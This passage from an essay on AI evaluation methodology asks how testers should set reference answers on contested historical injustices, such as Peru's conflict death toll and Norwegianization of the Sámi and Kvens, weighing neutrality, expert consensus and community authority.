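where N is the total, A and B are the lengths of the two lists, and M is the number of names on both. The two lists name 16 different people, so 24 deaths went unrecorded. With an overlap of 5 names instead of 2, the formula gives a total of 16, and only 3 people are missing. A large overlap means that the lists have nearly run out of people to find.

The calculation assumes that the population does not change, that analysts match the names correctly, that every victim has the same chance of getting onto a given list, and that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. Human rights data usually violate the last two assumptions. If one group collects names from one political party and a second group from its rival, few names will overlap and the formula will overestimate the deaths. If both groups talk to the same families, it will underestimate them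 (HRDAG, 2013). With three or more lists, analysts can try to model these problems instead of assuming they don't exist.

Peru's lists of deaths differed greatly in which side's killings they recorded. One human rights organisation attributed 92.5% of the deaths it had recorded to the state and 2.5% to the Shining Path, while nearly all the known Shining Path killings appeared only on the commission's own list. The lists therefore overlapped too little to estimate Shining Path killings directly. Instead, the commission's analysts estimated the killings by both sides together, then subtracted their estimate for the state alone. They estimated 31,331 killings by the Shining Path and 20,458 by the state.

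Rendon (2019), in *Capturing correctly*, rejected the subtraction. He estimated the Shining Path's killings directly in the 9 of 59 regions where the lists overlapped enough, and extrapolated to the others. He put the total at about 48,000 deaths and attributed more of them to the state than to the Shining Path. If he was right, the commission was wrong to name the Shining Path as the main killer.

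Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019), who had both worked on the original estimate, answered Rendon with a list that the commission never had, a government survey published in 2006 that recorded 20,468 victims. After matching it to the older lists, they counted 17,687 known victims of the Shining Path, which was more than Rendon's corresponding estimate of 15,089 for all its victims, known and unknown. They attributed his low estimate to his use of only the regions with large overlaps between lists, because large overlaps produce small estimates.

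Rendon replied that his main estimate was really 18,341, and that 17,687 is much closer to this than to 31,331. This argument is weak because 17,687 is a minimum, and being close to a minimum doesn't support an estimate of the total. His 18,341 also includes a share of the killings with no recorded perpetrator, while 17,687 does not. When HRDAG, in *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), distributed the unattributed deaths in the same way, the count of known Shining Path victims rose to 19,636, again above his estimate. His margin of error extends to 21,045, so he could still be right, but only if no more than about 1,400 of the group's killings nationwide were missing from every list.

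HRDAG also used two lists to make a rough estimate of how many killings were on neither. The estimate multiplies the number of names found only on one list by the number found only on the other, then divides by the number on both. For the Shining Path, this gives 6,294 × 9,002 / 4,340, or about 13,055 undocumented killings. HRDAG warned against relying on that figure because the lists were not independent, but the assumptions would have to be very wrong to bring it down to 1,400.

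Rendon's criticism of the subtraction itself was stronger. He showed that in 26 regions, the models the commission's analysts had chosen predicted negative numbers of killings for some combination of lists, which is impossible. He wanted the estimates retracted. Manrique-Vallier and Ball had been careful not to defend the original figures, and agreed that parts of the method needed improving.

A few months later they and a third author published *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019). This new estimate added the government survey, which included enough Shining Path killings to make the subtraction unnecessary. The paper gives two sets of results. The recommended set relies on a mild assumption that the lists include a good share of the victims, and the other mostly avoids that assumption.

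| Estimate | All deaths | By the Shining Path | By the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2003 | 69,280 | 31,331 | 20,458 |
| Rendon, 2019 | about 48,000 | 18,341 | more than the Shining Path |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, 2019, recommended | 58,234 | 33,736 | 22,331 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, 2019, alternative | 65,958 | 34,267 | 29,391 |

The recommended total is about 11,000 below the commission's and falls just outside the range of 61,007 to 77,551 that the analysts gave in 2003. The finding that the Shining Path killed more people than the state has held up better. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues put its probability at practically 100% on the recommended assumptions and about 90% on the others, though this would be more convincing from people who had no part in the original estimate. The method has had at least one success. In 2002 Ball and others used it to estimate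 from 4,400 documented deaths that about 10,000 Kosovo Albanians had died in the spring of 1999. By HRDAG's account, a name-by-name count published in 2011 came close to that figure.

If the reference answer is "69,280", a model would therefore be marked wrong for giving what may be the better number. It would be fairer to accept either figure if the model names its source, and to reject any total below the 34,962 victims whom investigators had already identified. A model could also be marked wrong for correctly giving one of the commission's own percentages, because the commission held the Shining Path responsible for 54% of the deaths reported to it, while its statisticians attributed 46% of the estimated total to the group.

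### Whether historians would do better

Bloody Sunday, the Irish homes and the Peruvian death toll are famous because something went wrong or because people fought over the result, so they can't be used to estimate how often inquiries fail. That would require sampling findings without knowing how they had turned out, and then checking them. Only the Peruvian inquiry was a truth commission. Widgery ran a judicial tribunal, and the Irish body was a statutory investigation chaired by a judge. Errors in scholarship are also harder to see. A prime minister may apologise in parliament when the government abandons an official report, but historians mostly just stop citing a book they no longer accept.

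The cases show that an official finding can be wrong about the central facts and stay official for decades. They give less support to the claim that historians will correct such errors, because academic historians played a small part in these corrections. A law professor and a second inquiry discredited Widgery's findings. In Ireland, survivors and their lawyers forced the concession, and in Peru, the commission's own statisticians lowered its figure.

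Scholars also have commitments. Almost every historian who has worked on French Algeria has felt the need to explain a personal relationship to the subject, usually in a preface, according to Eurozine's *Recent history and the new dangers of politicization*. These explanations are honest and let readers make allowances, but they don't make the books neutral. Historians also study some groups much less than others. Only a handful of researchers may work on a small minority, and then the constant correction expected of scholarship mostly doesn't happen.

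Commissions also often take their history from historians. Norway's commission, for instance, relied heavily on existing research. When this happens, a mistake in the research passes into the report, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. It makes sense to check where the commission got each finding. If it summarised published work, the tester should consult that work and any later research. If it collected the testimony or opened the archive itself, the tester should start with its report, which historians will also be relying on.

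One practical drawback of scholarship is that, unlike a report, it isn't a single text. Somebody has to decide which historians count, how many make a consensus, and what to do when they disagree, as Canadian historians do about the word "genocide". A tester who makes those decisions alone replaces the commission's judgement with their own, and where historians are split, there is no agreed scholarly answer to put in the answer key.

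## The case for presenting the dispute without deciding it

Citizens often still disagree about their country's past even when its historians do not. The third view is that a model should then set out the positions fairly, say who holds each one, and leave the decision to the user. A tester who takes this view would write a reference answer that lists the positions, and would mark a model down for omitting one or taking a side.

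The usual reason for leaving the dispute undecided is scale. When a columnist writes that Norway wronged the Kvens, readers know whose opinion it is and can easily find a columnist who disagrees. A popular model gives much the same answer to very many people, in private, and few of them know who decided what it would tell them. If its developer trained it to say that Norway wronged the Kvens, a single company, probably a foreign one, would be settling a question that Norwegians still argue about. Even someone who is certain that Norway did wrong can object to a company telling everyone so.

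OpenAI has made a similar argument about which instructions its models should obey. It wrote that if it trained them to decide this by its own view of what is good for society, it would be “adjudicating morality at a very broad level”.

But scale also makes a bad neutral answer worse. If a model answered that it was unclear whether Norway ever had an assimilation policy, it would mislead all those people.

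### Gutmann and Thompson on moral disagreement

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson give a philosophical basis for this view in *The Moral Foundations of Truth Commissions* (2000), although they were writing about commissions, not models. A commission that offers amnesty, as South Africa's did, gives up the chance to punish some of the guilty. Gutmann and Thompson thought that only a moral gain could justify this, that people with different outlooks should be able to accept the justification, and that the commission should live up to it in its own proceedings.

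They reject reconciliation as the justification if it means that a whole society comes to share one moral account of its past. Some victims have good reasons not to forgive, and a democracy can live with deep disagreement. They prefer an ideal they call reciprocity, in which citizens owe each other reasons the others could accept, even if nobody changes their mind. They also advise people to defend their position in the way that rejects as little as possible of the other side's.

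A model can follow that advice when it describes a dispute. It can explain that many Norwegian teachers believed their pupils would need Norwegian to find work, which a Kven critic can take seriously without excusing the policy. It can also explain that these teachers discouraged children from speaking their own language, which the teachers' defenders can take seriously too.

But Gutmann and Thompson recommend neutrality only on some questions. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), they treat abortion as a question on which both sides can appeal to principles the other should respect, and deny that this is true of racial segregation. A model that followed them would describe the abortion debate without taking sides, but would say that apartheid was wrong. They were also writing about citizens, who can answer back and vote. Their argument gives a commission good reason to leave some moral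 questions open, but extending it to a company's product requires further argument.

### What developers and the US government ask for

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. It wanted models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one because it guesses the user would like it. A user who sounds like a Norwegian patriot should therefore get the same account of Norwegianization as one who sounds like an angry Kven. OpenAI admits that its models “do not yet fully reflect” the Spec,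 as Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them “philosophically and practically similar”. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

The earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) required the model to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the model was to describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI made an exception for "fundamental human rights violations" such as genocide and slavery, which the model should clearly call wrong. It also ruled out "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing perspective.

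Norwegianization falls somewhere between those examples. The model should call it wrong if making children give up their language at school counts as a violation of fundamental rights, but not if it counts as a moral question like euthanasia. OpenAI gave no rule for telling the two apart.

OpenAI's 2025 text is clearer about silence. It describes refusing to discuss a polarising event as a kind of agenda, because a refusal endorses the status quo. One of its examples of a bad answer is a reply about Tiananmen Square that covers the founding of the People's Republic but leaves out the massacre. Presenting a dispute without deciding it is therefore different from avoiding the subject, and a tester should not credit a model with neutrality for changing the topic.

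Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies more on character than on rules. In Claude's constitution, it asks for high standards of honesty, and for nuance and sensitivity “in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement”. One trait it has trained into its models since early 2024 is avoiding strong partisan stances on issues that the model believes are complex and open to reasonable disagreement, which leaves the model to judge which issues those are.

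In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of what it calls political even-handedness. The tester sends a model two requests on the same issue from opposite political sides, and a model judge compares the replies. Claude is supposed to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth", Fortune (2025) reported. According to AI News, Anthropic tested two of its own models and several from other developers, repeated the grading with other judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5, and released the method and data. Anyone can therefore use the method with new pairs of requests about historical injustice.

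Comparing a model's answers to paired requests has limits. If one user asks for an essay on the harm that Canada's residential schools did and another asks for one on the good they did, a model could earn a high mark for writing two equally thorough essays, even though the second would be seriously misleading unless it mentioned the deaths. Equal depth is a sensible goal for a debate about tax rates, but the proportional rule in OpenAI's 2025 text works better for history because it gave each position attention according to how widely it was accepted and how well the evidence supported it.

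President Trump's order on “woke AI”, signed in July 2025, sets two principles for the models the US government buys. Vought (2025) explains them to federal agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to prioritise “historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity” and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

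The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma (quoted in Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Vought left the example out when he restated the principle. His guidance covers only federal procurement and expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. Agencies may ask a vendor how its model responds when information is “subject to individual interpretation”, and they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct violations. In October 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory.

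The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has mostly dropped the phrase “unbiased AI principles” from its new contract clause and removed the ban on “partisan or ideological judgments”, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must still make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty, so the clause keeps more of the truth-seeking principle than of the neutrality principle. However, the GSA may test models for “unsolicited ideological content” and can suspend a model at any time.

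The word “unsolicited” matters for historical questions. A user who asks whether Norway wronged the Kvens has asked for a judgement, so a model that gives one is not offering it unsolicited. It is harder to say whether a model should bring up residential schools when someone asks if it is all right to celebrate Canada Day. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec discusses a similar question about Independence Day and labels a reply that brings up injustices in the nation's past as a violation. A tester can avoid this problem by asking only questions that are plainly about the injustice.

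### Was the policy well meant?

A user might ask a model whether Norwegianization was well meant. The question contains a claim about causes, namely what officials wanted, and a moral claim that good intentions would make the policy less bad. A model that replied “some people think so and others disagree” would be neutral and nearly useless, because the archives contain a good deal about what officials wanted. A better neutral answer might read:

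From the second half of the nineteenth century, the Norwegian state tried to make the Sámi, Kvens and Forest Finns Norwegian in language and culture. Schools taught their children in Norwegian, and from 1902 the rules for selling state land in Finnmark favoured people who used it. Many families lost their language. Some officials believed that children who knew Norwegian would have better prospects. Others feared that Finnish speakers near the border would be loyal to Finland or Russia, and some considered the minority cultures inferior. Historians disagree about how much each motive mattered, and people disagree about whether good intentions would excuse anything. Some say that a teacher who believed she was helping should be judged by what she knew then. Others, including many Sámi and Kvens, say that the policy was an injustice whatever officials intended. Norway's truth commission wrote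 that public authorities must acknowledge injustice against all three groups.

The answer states the policy, the land rules and the loss of language as facts, and attributes only the judgements. It also states as fact that officials had several motives, and leaves open only how much each one mattered. It therefore contradicts anyone who says the policy was simply kind or simply malicious.

The answer isn't perfectly neutral, and probably no answer could be. Putting the commission last gives its position more weight, and a defender of the teachers might object, but putting the teachers last would annoy someone else. A tester can check whether an answer includes both positions and describes them in terms their holders would accept, but deducting marks for the order would be unreasonable.

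### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could do justice to people who disagree. One is Overton pluralism, in which a single reply covers the whole range of reasonable answers, as the answer about Norwegianization does. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable to voice. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) turned this into a score in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They asked people how well a model's reply represented their own view, grouped the people by viewpoint, and calculated the share of viewpoints the reply covered.

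Steerable pluralism means that the model can answer from a particular perspective when the user asks. A student could ask how a Kven organisation would judge the policy, then how a school inspector in 1900 would have defended it. This respects the user's choice but could produce a very misleading text. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a user asked for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, and the model wrote it but also mentioned that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. A tester could apply a similar safeguard by requiring that the inspector's defence not deny the policy's documented effects.

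Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as some population would. If 70% of Norwegians thought the policy unjust, the model would call it unjust in about 70% of conversations. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a poor way to answer a person, who sees one reply and can't tell that other users got a different one.

Matching a model's replies to the views of a population also leaves small minorities with little representation. Kvens are commonly estimated to number 10,000 to 15,000, in a country of about 5.6 million people. If they all held a view that nobody else shared, a model that matched the Norwegian population would express it in fewer than three of every thousand replies. A model that matched the population of Finnmark would express it far more often, so the developer's choice of population largely determines the result.

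For a question about historical injustice, the Overton form is the most suitable default, and the steerable form is useful when someone asks for it. Both still require someone to decide which positions are reasonable.

### False balance

Critics object that presenting both sides makes a weak position look as strong as a good one. A reader who knows nothing about residential schools and finds one paragraph on the harm and one on the benefits will conclude that the evidence is about even. Tests have measured how often models distort history in this way.

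Adding a sentence about which side most experts take may not be enough. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, the psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told participants how many economists agreed or disagreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from an economist on each side were worse at distinguishing near-consensus from real division than those who saw only the numbers. People may react differently to a history they have a stake in than to claims about economics. Still, a tester should check how much space an answer gives each side as well as how it describes expert opinion.

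Defenders of neutrality reply that it was meant only for moral judgements and legal labels, such as whether "genocide" is the right word, and that an AI answer can still describe events plainly. For example, disputes about Norway's guilt don't make it uncertain that schools taught Kven children in Norwegian.

This reply is mostly right. It deals with the crude cases and roughly matches the line between factual and moral questions in OpenAI's 2025 text. It also rules out attributing every claim to a source, a bad habit that can pass for caution. "According to Canada's truth commission, thousands of children died at residential schools" is accurate, but it casts unwarranted doubt on an established event by suggesting that somebody reputable has found otherwise. Attribution is appropriate for the commission's judgement of what the deaths amounted to, or for an estimate that depends on the method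 used.

Causes are harder to classify, because a claim about motives may rest on a clear document or on a historian's interpretation of hundreds of unclear ones. The reply also goes too far if it requires neutrality on every moral judgement. Gutmann and Thompson would not be neutral about segregation, and OpenAI did not want its models to be neutral about slavery. If grave wrongs are exceptions, people who think that forced assimilation was a grave wrong will ask why it isn't an exception too. Pointing out that other people disagree doesn't answer them, since slavery also had many defenders.

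### Who decides that there is a dispute

A rule of neutrality on disputed questions rewards people for starting disputes. If a model always presents both sides, a few determined people with a website can get it to present an established fact as one of two positions, even if they persuade nobody.

Selecting views by how many people hold them would exclude those of the smallest campaigns. For Sorensen and colleagues, an answer can count as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The second criterion allows popular errors. While Widgery's findings on Bloody Sunday were still official, many people in Britain presumably believed them, and the families of the dead were a small minority with much better evidence. OpenAI's 2025 rule, which combined acceptance with evidential support, gives no clear result when the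 more widely accepted view has weaker evidence.

Deferring to experts works better for questions about events and causes than for moral ones, because historians have no special authority over whether good intentions excuse a policy. Governments and developers have even less standing to decide that, and both have interests of their own. The GSA clause, for instance, lets the government test models for “other factors determined by the Government”.

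A more promising test is whether people would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. The blogger at Dead Wild Roses questions the word "genocide" while accepting the harm that residential schools did, so a model should describe that dispute. The reader in the comments denies a documented policy, and a model should correct that claim, however many people share it. A campaign can't easily create a dispute that passes this test, because it would have to accept the facts.

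Someone still has to establish those facts, so even a neutral answer key has to draw on a commission's findings, historical scholarship or both. Disagreement among informed people also doesn't show that a moral question is open. A woman who lost her language at a Norwegian boarding school may think a model wrongs her merely by listing "it was well meant" as one of the positions. She would probably want to know who decided that her injury was a matter of opinion and why they didn't consult her.

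## The case for giving affected communities the authority

Under the fourth view, the communities that suffered an injustice would have authority over the reference answer, so the woman who lost her language at a Norwegian boarding school would have a say in it. A tester would ask these communities to write the answer, or at least approve it, and would mark a model down for contradicting them.

One reason to give affected communities the authority is that they know things the archives leave out. Stortinget (2018), the Norwegian parliament, printed a long list of comments that the Norwegian Kven Association had collected before the truth commission started work. Some people recalled teachers holding pupils back as too immature for school, when the children hadn't understood Norwegian. A school register would probably record only the immaturity. Someone else asked who the experts were, and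 answered that they were the people who had been through Norwegianization.

Supporters also point out that officials have disbelieved affected communities before. If a state that suppressed a language appoints the body that writes the history of that suppression, the people who lost the language have good reason to want control over how others tell their story.

But assimilation can destroy the knowledge this argument relies on. At the hearing transcribed in Stortinget's *Referat fra åpen høring i kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen* (2024), Unni Elisabeth Huru of the Norwegian Kven Association, who had learned at 59 that she was Kven, asked members of parliament how she was supposed to explain Kven culture to them. The archives may not help much either. According to *Kveners rettigheter* (2026), a statement from Nordkalottfolket, a party in the Sámi Parliament, the commission found very little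 material on Kven history. On some questions, then, what people like Huru can piece together may be the best evidence available, even with large gaps.

### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gave the complaint about being disbelieved its usual name, testimonial injustice. It occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of a prejudice about who they are. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The white jury convicts him of rape although the evidence shows that he almost certainly didn't do it. Fricker thinks the jurors also wrong him as a knower, because they don't treat him as someone who can know what happened and tell them.

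A model can do something similar through its choice of verbs. Suppose it writes that a headmaster “reported” that the food was good and that former pupils “claim” they went hungry. Both statements may be accurate, but if the evidence is equally strong on each side, the wording gives the headmaster extra credibility for no reason, and a tester can deduct marks for that.

Fricker proposes that hearers notice their prejudice and correct for it by giving the speaker the credibility the speaker would have received without it. She doesn't ask them to believe every witness. Her argument supports treating testimony as serious evidence, but it doesn't show that the witness's community should have final authority.

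A supporter could reply that outsiders are bad at noticing their own prejudices, so it is safer to take the decision away from them. This argument has some merit, and the Irish survivors whose testimony a commission collected and then set aside would probably agree with it. But members of one affected group can also be prejudiced against another, so prejudice could still affect the decision if affected communities made it.

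### OCAP and CARE

Indigenous organisations have already written rules about who controls information. First Nations in Canada developed the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, after outsiders had long studied them without giving them much say. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles, which are for Indigenous peoples everywhere and are meant to complement the usual rules for open data. Those rules encourage researchers to share data but don't address who has power over the people it describes.

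Neither set of principles was written with tests of chatbots in mind, but it is fairly easy to work out what they would require.

| Principle | Meaning | What a tester would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership (OCAP) | A First Nation owns its information collectively. | Get the nation's agreement, as well as the witness's, before using testimony |
| Control (OCAP) | The nation decides how others collect and use the information. | Accept conditions, or a refusal |
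| Access (OCAP) | The nation can see information about itself, whoever holds it. | Share the questions, the models' answers and the scores |
| Possession (OCAP) | The nation physically holds the data. | Leave recordings and transcripts on the nation's own servers |
| Collective benefit (CARE) | The community gains from the use of its data. | Show what the community gets from the test, such as corrected answers |
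| Authority to control (CARE) | Indigenous peoples govern data about themselves. | Give their institutions a formal role in decisions |
| Responsibility (CARE) | Users of the data account for what they do with it. | Report back, and help train local people to run tests |
| Ethics (CARE) | The community's rights and wellbeing come first. | Ask the community what could cause harm, including later reuse |

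Having a nation hold the test materials suits testers, who already want to keep their questions off the internet. A model that has seen the answer key in training will get a misleadingly high score. But other researchers need to check the test, and a nation that holds all the materials can refuse them access.

By contrast, the mandate of Norway's commission, which Stortinget printed in full, sent the collected stories to the National Archives and restricted access to researchers who follow ethical guidelines. This protects the witnesses' privacy but would fail the OCAP test of possession because a state body holds the material.

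OCAP and CARE are about data and don't mention truth. A First Nation could use OCAP to stop a tester from using a recording about a child's death at a residential school, but not to decide whether the child died.

### What Sámi institutions ask for

Maren Benedicte Nystad Storslett sits on the governing council of the Sámi Parliament, the elected assembly of the Sámi in Norway, and has spoken about AI at two UN meetings. In *Side event for Permanent Forum 2026*, Storslett (2026) said that the Sámi have a right to decide how others use their information and cultural heritage. She wanted developers to build AI on accurate data so that it doesn't portray Indigenous peoples through racism and stereotypes. She also asked for funding for Sámi-led centres of expertise.

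In Geneva, Storslett went further, arguing in *Innlegg ved panelsamtale under FNs ekspertmekanisme for urfolks rettigheter (EMRIP)* that free, prior and informed consent must apply across “the entire lifecycle of AI systems”. People know this principle mainly from disputes over mines and wind farms, where it requires developers to get an Indigenous people's agreement before starting work. She wanted Indigenous institutions to “steward and quality-assure” AI systems, and warned that data centres were already putting pressure on Sámi land.

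She didn't ask in either speech for authority over what chatbots say about Norwegianization. Her request for quality assurance comes closest, but it could mean that Sámi experts correct a model's mistakes or that they decide what counts as a mistake. Having them correct mistakes is much easier to defend.

The Sámi AI Lab, a research group at the Sámi University of Applied Sciences and UiT The Arctic University of Norway, is developing a test called the Sámi Understanding Benchmark as a master's project. It will check how well models handle Sámi language and culture before anyone uses them in places like schools and clinics. The lab doesn't list the history of Norwegianization among its subjects, so a model could presumably do well on the finished benchmark and still give a poor account of the boarding schools.

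Sámi language technologists in Tromsø explain why community members need to check what models write. In *The Ethical Question*, Wiechetek, Pirinen and colleagues (2024) report that only 7 of 45 Wikipedias in Indigenous languages of the far north had native speakers among their authors. Models trained on such text learn the mistakes of outsiders and beginners. The technologists want language experts from the community to evaluate the output, and developers to credit the owners of the data and give the community the finished tools for free. *Data colonialism and indigenous languages in AI* (2026), a review of projects for Irish, Māori, Guaraní and Inuktitut, also treats genuine community control as essential.

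Language is a stronger reason than history to give affected communities the authority. A historian who isn't Sámi can check a date, but only someone who reads South Sámi, which has about 300 to 500 speakers, will notice if a model's answer in that language means the opposite of its answer in Norwegian.

### Teachers in Hawaii

For *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025), Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues surveyed 15 educators and interviewed 4 from Hawaiian public schools with immersion programmes, where teachers work mainly in Hawaiian. The study was about computer science lessons, but history also came up. One teacher complained that ChatGPT showed colonization in a “positive light” and glorified the people who came to Hawaii. She feared that a whole generation might come to see its own culture that way. Another respondent worried about AI misinterpreting Hawaiian culture and “becoming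 some kind of authority over it”.

Even so, 12 of the 15 said they would use an AI tool designed for immersion schools, and the other 3 were unsure. Most of them seem to want a better tool that they help make.

This was a small study of opinions. The researchers didn't collect answers from ChatGPT and count how many praised colonization. The teacher who made that complaint was neither Hawaiian nor local, according to Mhasakar and colleagues. She may well have been right, but if so, an outsider noticed the problem, which counts against the view that only members of a community can judge.

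A school librarian said that Western citation usually credits whoever wrote a story down, whereas a Hawaiian story also includes where it came from and who passed it on. This matters for writing reference answers, because a model that cites only the book leaves out part of what makes the story credible to the people who tell it.

### From consultation to a veto

A tester can share power with a community to very different degrees. The least demanding is consultation, in which the tester sends out draft questions, reads the comments and then decides alone. Norway's parliament consulted this way on the commission's mandate in 2018. It sent the Sámi Parliament and the Kven and Norwegian-Finnish organisations one draft in March and another in May, met most of them, and revised the text again. Consultation takes the tester little effort and can catch offensive or ignorant questions, but more of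 the burden falls on the people consulted. Huru reminded the 2024 hearing that her association's representatives were unpaid volunteers who were expected to tell parliament what the problem was.

Paid annotation means hiring members of the community to mark the models' answers. If three people each spend ten minutes on each of 300 answers, that is 150 hours of work. The Kven Association wanted the commission to pay its witnesses and advisers by the hour, because leaving them unpaid can suggest that their knowledge isn't worth much. Annotators can change the scores but not the questions, and a fault in an answer may go unrecorded if the tester's form has no box for it.

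A tester can go further by writing the questions, reference answers and marking rules together with the community. This can take months, and small organisations need funding to take part. Working together also does the most to change what the test covers. An outsider who thinks of Norwegianization as a school policy would ask about schools, but the comments the Kven Association collected also mention official surveillance of Kvens and a passport requirement at Skibotn that lasted until 1978.

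A veto lets the community block a question, a reference answer or the publication of the whole test. A veto seems right for a witness's own story, which she may have told in confidence. A veto over everything is harder to justify, because readers would trust the results less if they knew an institution could suppress scores it disliked, and because a fact in a public archive doesn't belong to one group alone.

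### Who speaks for the group

All of these arrangements require the tester to decide whom to ask, and the history of the Norwegian commission shows how difficult that is. Sámi politicians, inspired by South Africa, had been calling for an investigation since 2004, but the responsible ministry didn't want one. According to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen om Sannhet og forsoning*, a leaked 2016 memo showed that officials feared documenting the consequences would make people expect the state to address them.

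The affected groups were also divided. Influential people on both the Sámi and the Kven side thought a commission was the wrong way forward, and a majority of the Sámi Parliament, but not all of it, decided to press on. The Norwegian-Finnish Association was the only organisation to oppose the commission outright in the consultation. It didn't explain why in its printed email to parliament, but it wrote that the language its people lost was Finnish, not Kven, and asked for commissioners who weren't all academics. The Kvenland Association objected to calling the body a truth commission, while the Sámi Parliament and the Norwegian Kven Association wanted that name.

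The commission's 2018 mandate did not include the Forest Finns. Their representatives wrote to the commission to ask to be included, and the commissioners discussed the request at three meetings before agreeing on 9 May 2019. Parliament did not object as long as the change required no extra money or time. A tester who had consulted only the groups named in the mandate would have missed a people whom the policy had also harmed.

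One solution is to pick a recognised organisation. Although 29 bodies took part in the committee's hearing, a committee report from Stortinget (2017) said that the commission needed expertise that the Sámi Parliament and the Norwegian Kven Association would recognise. Stortinget took most of the commissioners from the groups' nominations, but appointed them as experts who represented only themselves.

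The Sámi Parliament is at least elected, but the Kvens have no such assembly. In 2024 Huru said her association had 1,600 members, which is 11% to 16% of all Kvens on the usual estimate. The association's 2018 submission cited research that put the number of Kvens at 50,000 or more, which would lower the share to about 3%. Two other organisations appeared beside hers at the hearing, including the Norwegian-Finnish one, whose members don't want to be called Kvens. Huru told the committee not to expect the three to give the same answers.

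Elected representatives also disagree. Runar Myrnes Balto, who spoke for the Sámi Parliament's governing council, thought the assembly broadly agreed that the report gave a correct, though not complete, picture of the policy. A Labour representative, Arild Pettersen Inga, recalled that the assembly had been divided over how to proceed when it began work on the report. Some votes were close, and the parties differed over whether the state had to repair the damage before anyone could talk of reconciliation.

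Other Sámi were much more critical. Aslat Holmberg, president of the Saami Council, which represents Sámi across national borders, called investigating the Sámi and the Finnish-descended minorities together “a failure from the very start”. He accepted that the Finnish-descended groups had gone through Norwegianization but said that “they are also settlers”, according to Eye on the Arctic's *Norway truth commission details country's dark history of assimilation* (2023). Several groups had complained that the commission was too secretive. Helga West, a Sámi researcher from Finland, doubted that the Nordic countries needed the truth commission model, since scholars had already documented the assimilation and the Sámi knew what had happened to them. Arctic Circle's *Reclaiming Truth*, written from the Sámi Parliament's perspective, drew on nearly 90 responses from the Sámi community and warned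 that there could be no reconciliation while the state kept breaking its promises.

Most of these disagreements are about the process, the remedies and who should be included in the account. Holmberg and Balto could accept the same account of the boarding schools. So a tester who needs to know what happened may find more agreement than the quarrels suggest, but one who asks a single organisation for “the Sámi view” of the commission will hear only some of the views Sámi people hold.

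### Can membership make an answer true?

The most serious objection to community authority is that it would make facts depend on who states them. An answer would count as correct if the right people approved it, even if the evidence contradicted it.

A dispute in Norway is a good test of this. Stortinget's *Sannhets- og forsoningskommisjonen Skriftlige innspill fra inviterte instanser* (2024) includes a Kven-Finnish submission that accuses the truth commission of falsifying history. The commission had cited Ottar, a chieftain who sailed north around Norway in the late ninth century and described the hunters and fishers he passed, and had identified them all as Sámi. The submission objects that the old sources don't use that word, and argues from later records, including a 1769 census, that the coastal “Finns” of northern Norway really were Finns.

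Most scholars read the word in Ottar's account as meaning Sámi, with good reason, since Norwegians went on calling the Sámi Finns for centuries. But if each affected group had authority over the facts of its own past, a tester would have to accept both versions, because the same passage belongs to the past of both groups. The tester can only choose between them by looking at the evidence. Checking the census and the other sources also treats the people behind the submission better than dismissing them would, because it takes their evidence seriously.

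Defenders of community authority can reply that they never meant it to cover what happened, which should be settled by evidence. A community could still decide what a model should call its members, what an answer should emphasise and how it should use testimony. This division works well for testimony. A woman who told the commission about her schooldays is the best judge of whether a summary is faithful to what she meant, even if archival records later show that she got the year wrong.

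Emphasis is less straightforward. The commission reported that Kvens were among the early colonizers of the north and had the Crown's support. Holmberg would presumably want an answer about the Kvens to mention this, while a Kven organisation might prefer to leave it out of an answer about how the state treated them. Either choice affects how readers see the other group. A community can reasonably ask a model to begin with the harm done to that community, but not to omit an established fact that matters to another group's history.

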